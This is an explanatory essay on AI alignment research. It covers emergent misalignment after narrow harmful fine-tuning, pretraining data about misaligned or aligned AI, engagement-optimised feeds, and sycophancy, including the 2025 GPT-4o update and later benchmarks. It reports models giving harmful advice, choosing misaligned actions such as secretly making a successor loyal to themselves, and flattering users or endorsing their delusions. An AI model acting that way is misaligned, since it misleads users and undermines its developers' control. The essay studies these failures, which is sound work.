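Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) argue that narrow misalignment, where a model gives bad answers on one subject and behaves normally on all others, is harder to learn than general misalignment. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice tended to produce general misalignment. To get a model that was misaligned only about medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour on other subjects. The general solution also fitted the training data better and was less sensitive to small disturbances of the network.

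One plausible reason is that the narrow solution has two parts: a tendency to give harmful advice, and a condition that switches this tendency off outside medicine. If the training data contain only medical questions, the condition never improves the fit, so training doesn't encourage it. This amounts to a preference for simplicity, but unlike the simplicity prior that Armstrong and Mindermann studied, it depends on what the network has already learned. Marks and colleagues similarly suggest that training tends to reuse characters learned in pretraining instead of building new behaviour. They cite an analysis of GPT-4o, which found a pattern of internal activity that strengthens after such fine-tuning. In pretraining text, the same pattern is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Artificially strengthening or weakening it made misaligned answers more or less common.

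Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that the whole model takes on an evil character. They fine-tuned models of 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice. They then gave the models 822 real user prompts that a malicious assistant could plausibly answer in a harmful way. For each prompt, they measured how far its internal representation in the original model was from the average representation of the training prompts.

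Prompts closer to the training data led to more harmful answers. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answer was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for models without the harmful training. When the researchers merely instructed a model to be evil, they found no such relationship. They also report that the internal change caused by insecure code was often quite different from the one caused by bad medical advice. Cancelling the insecure-code change in a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

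These results count against a complete change of character, in which the assistant would be equally malicious everywhere, but they leave room for a weaker version. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona by consistent values, not identical behaviour, and a person with bad values might show them more in some situations than in others. The correlation is also a little stronger than it would be for individual prompts, because the researchers averaged the harmfulness scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the variation within each group. The scores came from a language model and correlated at only about 0.6 with human ratings.

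Whichever explanation is right, Li and colleagues found the same mechanism that made learning safer in the experiment by Wynn and colleagues. What a system learns about one situation spreads to others that its representation treats as similar, and whether this helps depends on which situations those are. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The code versions led to 52.5% less misalignment on average than the advice versions. The format had a large effect on how far the lesson spread, even though a person would consider telling someone to take the wrong dose equally harmful in a sentence and in a program.

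### What pretraining text contributes

A model can also learn a behaviour from descriptions of it, without any examples. In a 2023 experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. Pretraining text contains many descriptions of AI systems, including fictional ones that deceive people or seize power, so a model might learn from it to expect an assistant to do such things.

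In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first model was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed as much text about AI as they could, replacing about 9% of the data. For the other two, they added invented documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the training text. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

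The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one scenario, the model had to design its successor and could make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly faithful to the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning. The added documents covered only the scenarios in the first group of questions.

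| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The first group of scenarios partly tests memory, since the researchers had generated nearly 3,000 documents of each kind per scenario on average. The fall from 40% to 6% in the other scenarios is better evidence that the model learned something general. The evidence that negative documents cause harm is weaker, because their effect was small and did not extend to new scenarios. Random guessing would produce 50%, so even the worst result may reflect near-random choice more than a tendency to pick the bad action. But ordinary text led to more misaligned choices than text with most mentions of AI removed.

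These differences partly survived even a large amount of fine-tuning, first on about two million conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one whose pretraining included documents about well-behaved AI.

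Two other results don't fit a simple Bayesian account. After fine-tuning, the model that had seen extra documents about misbehaving AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away later. Timing also mattered, since adding positive documents only in the last 1% of training before fine-tuning led to 15.2% misaligned choices, compared with 13.2% when the researchers spread about ten times as many throughout. Under Bayes' rule, a tenth of the evidence would normally have a much smaller effect, regardless of when the model saw it.

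The researchers trained each version only once because of the cost, so some differences could be due to chance. The questions were short and had only two answers, and the models were far smaller than commercial ones. The positive documents also lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points, and they did not protect the models from emergent misalignment. An assistant can therefore start with good tendencies and still generalise badly from a narrow set of harmful examples.

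*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on third-person stories about human characters sometimes adopted the characters' traits when acting as an assistant, although the stories didn't describe the assistant. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), patterns of internal activity associated with character traits form early in pretraining. Patterns extracted at that stage could still be used to strengthen or weaken those traits in a finished 7-billion-parameter model. This supports the view that fine-tuning mostly adjusts tendencies that pretraining has already created.

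### A source of normative assumptions

Human writing is full of the normative assumptions that, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, a learner cannot get from behaviour alone. People describe smokers who wish they could stop, friends who regret a purchase and relatives who say they love a present when they don't. Pretraining could therefore supply these assumptions, which a preference for simplicity does not. For example, a pretrained model will presumably favour the explanation that Ruth wants to stop smoking over the explanation that she always does what she hates, because hardly anyone writes about people who behave that way.

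However, the useful assumptions come mixed with many others. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* warns that an assistant built from fragments of many speakers may value things its developers never intended. A designer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can state that assumption, so others can work out where it fails. But nobody wrote down the assumptions that old bird names imply the 19th century or that bad advice matters less in the form of code, and researchers discovered them by fine-tuning models and seeing what else changed.

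A more human-like prior would not prevent all of these errors. If a colleague secretly put security flaws into other people's programs, people would reasonably suspect them of dishonesty in other matters too. The generalisation from insecure code to malice is therefore fairly human-like, and it causes harm because the training examples imply a character that nobody would want in an assistant. The control with requested code suggests that stating the purpose of each action in the training examples is an easy precaution. But a developer can do this only after noticing that the examples could suggest something unintended.

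These experiments suggest that pretraining is a good source of possible assumptions about what people value, but that those assumptions should be tested before they are trusted. Most of the experiments measured whether a judge considered a model's answers good or bad. A more direct test would give a model a few choices made by someone whose values the researchers had established separately, including some choices the person regrets. It would then ask the model to predict what the person would endorse in new situations where the likely explanations disagree, such as whether someone who has always kept to a path would still want to when crossing the grass is quicker. Comparing its predictions with those of a model that knew only what people value on average would show whether it had learned anything about that person.

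## Deployed systems that infer preferences from user behaviour

Operators of social media feeds and chatbots have far more data than any of the experiments described so far. Every day, millions of people make their own choices about what to click, watch and reply to, and when to leave. If a shortage of data were the main obstacle to learning what people want, these systems should do well. But nobody knows the users' true rewards, so researchers usually compare what people do with what they say they want.

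### A feed ranked by predicted engagement

In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply, share the post or linger on it for at least two minutes. This method treats engagement as a sign that the user wants to see the post. Economists call preferences inferred from choices "revealed preferences" and those that people report "stated preferences".

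Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, measured how far the two differ. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table gives the average difference between the two feeds in standard deviations. A positive number means the algorithm's feed scored higher.

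| Participants' judgement | Algorithm compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

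Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. So the algorithm held people's attention while choosing political tweets they said they wanted less than those in the chronological feed. The difference in stated preference is modest, though. If the ratings followed a normal distribution, a random political tweet from the algorithm would be rated higher than a random one from the chronological feed about 45% of the time.

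Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's 20 or so tweets by that person's stated preferences and kept the top ten. This feed had less anger and partisanship than the algorithm's. But partisanship fell almost entirely because the feed had fewer tweets from the other political side, and hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. In a variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell without losing those tweets. Participants never rated the re-ranked feed separately, and it was bound to satisfy their stated preferences best because it was ranked by them. About half the tweets available for re-ranking came from the algorithm, so they may have included few civil ones from opponents.

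The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and judging tweets one at a time is different from scrolling past them. The algorithm also influences the chronological feed, because people tend to follow accounts it has shown them. The audit can't explain the gap either. Twitter earned money from advertising, so it had a reason to hold people's attention whether or not they were glad of it.

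### When longer visits are worth less

A platform run only for its users' welfare could make the same mistake. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest hoped the host would take it away.

In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a considered side. The considered side decides whether to visit the platform at all. After each item, it is still interested with probability q. Once it has lost interest, the impulsive side may keep the user there anyway, with probability p for each further item. An item is worth v on average while the considered side is interested and nothing afterwards, and each item takes up time that would have been worth W elsewhere. For someone who visits, the expected length and value of a visit are

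items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that the user wanted, and the second covers the part they would rather have skipped. The table shows invented cases with v = 4 and W = 1.

| Content | p | q | Items per visit | Value per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 15 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.95 | 20 | 60 |
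| Hard to put down | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| Harder to put down | 0.9375 | 0.8 | 20 | 0 |
| Harder still | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that measures only the length of visits can't distinguish the second row from the fourth. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only p, the content that maximises engagement leaves the user with a value of zero. If the platform changes p slightly further in the same direction, the user stops visiting, which would puzzle operators who had seen engagement rise steadily until then.

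Recording more visits wouldn't solve this. A visit consists of two waiting times, one governed by q and the other by p, so swapping the two values leaves the whole distribution of visit lengths unchanged. With q = 0.8 and p = 0.5, an average visit lasts six items and is worth 14. Swapping the values keeps the average at six items but reduces the worth to 2. This is another case of partial identifiability, and it arises with visit length, which platforms measure constantly.

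Engagement can mislead even when users aren't acting on impulse, since a long series of instructional videos may keep people watching longer than one short video that answers their question. However, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement is nearly optimal for users if none of the content is very hard to stop watching or reading and all of it is about equally valuable. They suggest using surveys to find out whether a platform meets these conditions. Users in the fourth row want to see five items on average but see 20, so asking how long they had meant to stay would reveal the problem. A few such answers could be more useful than millions of recorded visits, as the eleventh walk in the park was more informative than the first ten.

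The model treats the preferences of a person's considered side as their real ones. This is a normative assumption, though many people would accept it in the case of crisps.

### The case for trusting behaviour

Economists have traditionally given more weight to what people choose than to what they say. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that stated preferences may not predict behaviour, and that people may give the answers they think a researcher expects. People can say they want less anger and more science without giving anything up, but watching a video takes time they could spend on something else. On this view, people who say they dislike angry political tweets but keep reading them are describing the person they would like to be.

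Parts of the audit support this position. Overall, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so engagement contains information about what they want. Their stated preferences were also biased, because selecting tweets by those preferences removed the other side's tweets. A designer who values exposure to opponents would have to overrule both users' stated preferences and their clicks.

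However, people reveal preferences by deleting an account as well as by clicking, and deleting an account is probably a more deliberate choice than watching the next video. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve user retention. If so, even a designer who trusts only behaviour has a reason to survey users, because their answers help predict whether they will come back. The case for trusting behaviour over survey answers seems strongest when people choose deliberately and know the consequences, and few choices in a feed meet those conditions.

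### An update that its testers liked

Chatbots can ask users directly what they think of an answer. OpenAI's ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, lets them rate each answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's general instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

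OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of users. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

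Adding a new signal can change which answer a system prefers. In a hypothetical case, suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while users' votes, the new signal, score the flattering one 0.5 higher. If the votes have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the system prefers the flattering answer when 0.5w > 0.3(1 − w), or when w exceeds 37.5%. Collecting more votes would then only increase the system's confidence in the wrong answer.

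OpenAI's tests missed the problem for several reasons. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users suggested that people liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users. The trial was a poor check on the training because both relied on users' immediate approval, so a bias in that approval would have made the model look better in both.

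OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some updates early. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. These changes are sensible, but long-term satisfaction is harder to measure and takes longer to observe.

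The explanation is OpenAI's own early assessment. OpenAI did not report how the update would have behaved without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from users' votes.

### How much blame belongs to users' preferences

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy in three small open models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. After training on example answers, every model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one model, the largest increase in agreement with users' opinions after the example-answer stage came later than preference training, when the model was rewarded for answers that a program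 can check.

Human approval may still contribute to sycophancy. Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly the training data activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy. In all three models, the preferred answers activated it more than the rejected ones on average, so the preference data favoured sycophancy. Larger models that had undergone preference training wrote many of the example answers, so the bias could have entered that way. GPT-4o is also a different kind of model with different data. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that users' votes explain most sycophancy, since developers choose the example answers.

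### Sycophancy in current models

More recent models still adjust their answers to what users seem to believe. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, tested 18 models on 349 factual claims, such as whether daily social media use makes teenagers anxious. They wrote 32 prompts for each claim, with the user's attitude ranging from sceptical to convinced, and left out prompts that supplied new evidence. Other language models then estimated how much confidence in the claim each prompt and each answer expressed. The score is 100 × β in

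log odds in the answer = α + β × log odds in the prompt

Each claim has its own α to account for how plausible the claim is to begin with. Suppose a model sounds 50% confident when the user sounds 50% confident. If the user instead sounds 90% confident, a model with a score of 28 will sound about 65% confident, and one with a score of 70 will sound about 82% confident.

Among the leading models of August 2026, scores in conversation ranged from 1 (indistinguishable from zero) for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 7. All 18 models scored higher when the user set them a task instead of discussing the claim, even though Botas and colleagues counted only tasks where the truth clearly mattered. On these tasks, Claude Fable 5 scored 19, GPT-5.6 Sol 18 and GLM-5.2 70. A model that corrects users in conversation may therefore still write a false claim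 into a report when asked to.

The exact numbers depend on the method. Switching from one of the two judging models to the other raised every model's score on tasks by 6 to 34 points but hardly changed the rankings. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that phrasing the same input as a question instead of an assertion substantially changes measured sycophancy. A low score isn't always good, because a model that never changed its answer, even when given good evidence, would score zero.

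### Whether people want to be flattered

Ordinary feedback may not remove sycophancy, because people don't always dislike it at first. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

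Across four studies, *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) separates several facets of sycophancy and finds that people associate excitement, but not obsequiousness, with positive qualities. Whether users "prefer sycophancy" therefore depends partly on the facet in question, and a single thumbs-up can't show which part of an answer someone liked.

User behaviour may also make harmful responses look preferred. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with chatbots, cites research in which conversations tended to continue for longer when a chatbot endorsed a user's delusions. The correlation doesn't establish whether the endorsements or the longer conversations came first, but a system that learned from conversation length could count those endorsements as successes.

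Asking people about Twitter's political tweets exposed a problem that engagement had hidden. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people's answers alone would have hidden the problem, because they rated the sycophantic chatbot more highly and were more willing to return to it. The researchers could see the effect on apologies only because they had randomly assigned people to the two versions. Even then, they had heard one side of each conflict, so they couldn't know who was at fault or whether a particular person would have been right to apologise. They also collected the ratings straight after the conversation. Asking again some months later, when people knew how the conflict had turned out, would better test whether they endorsed the advice.
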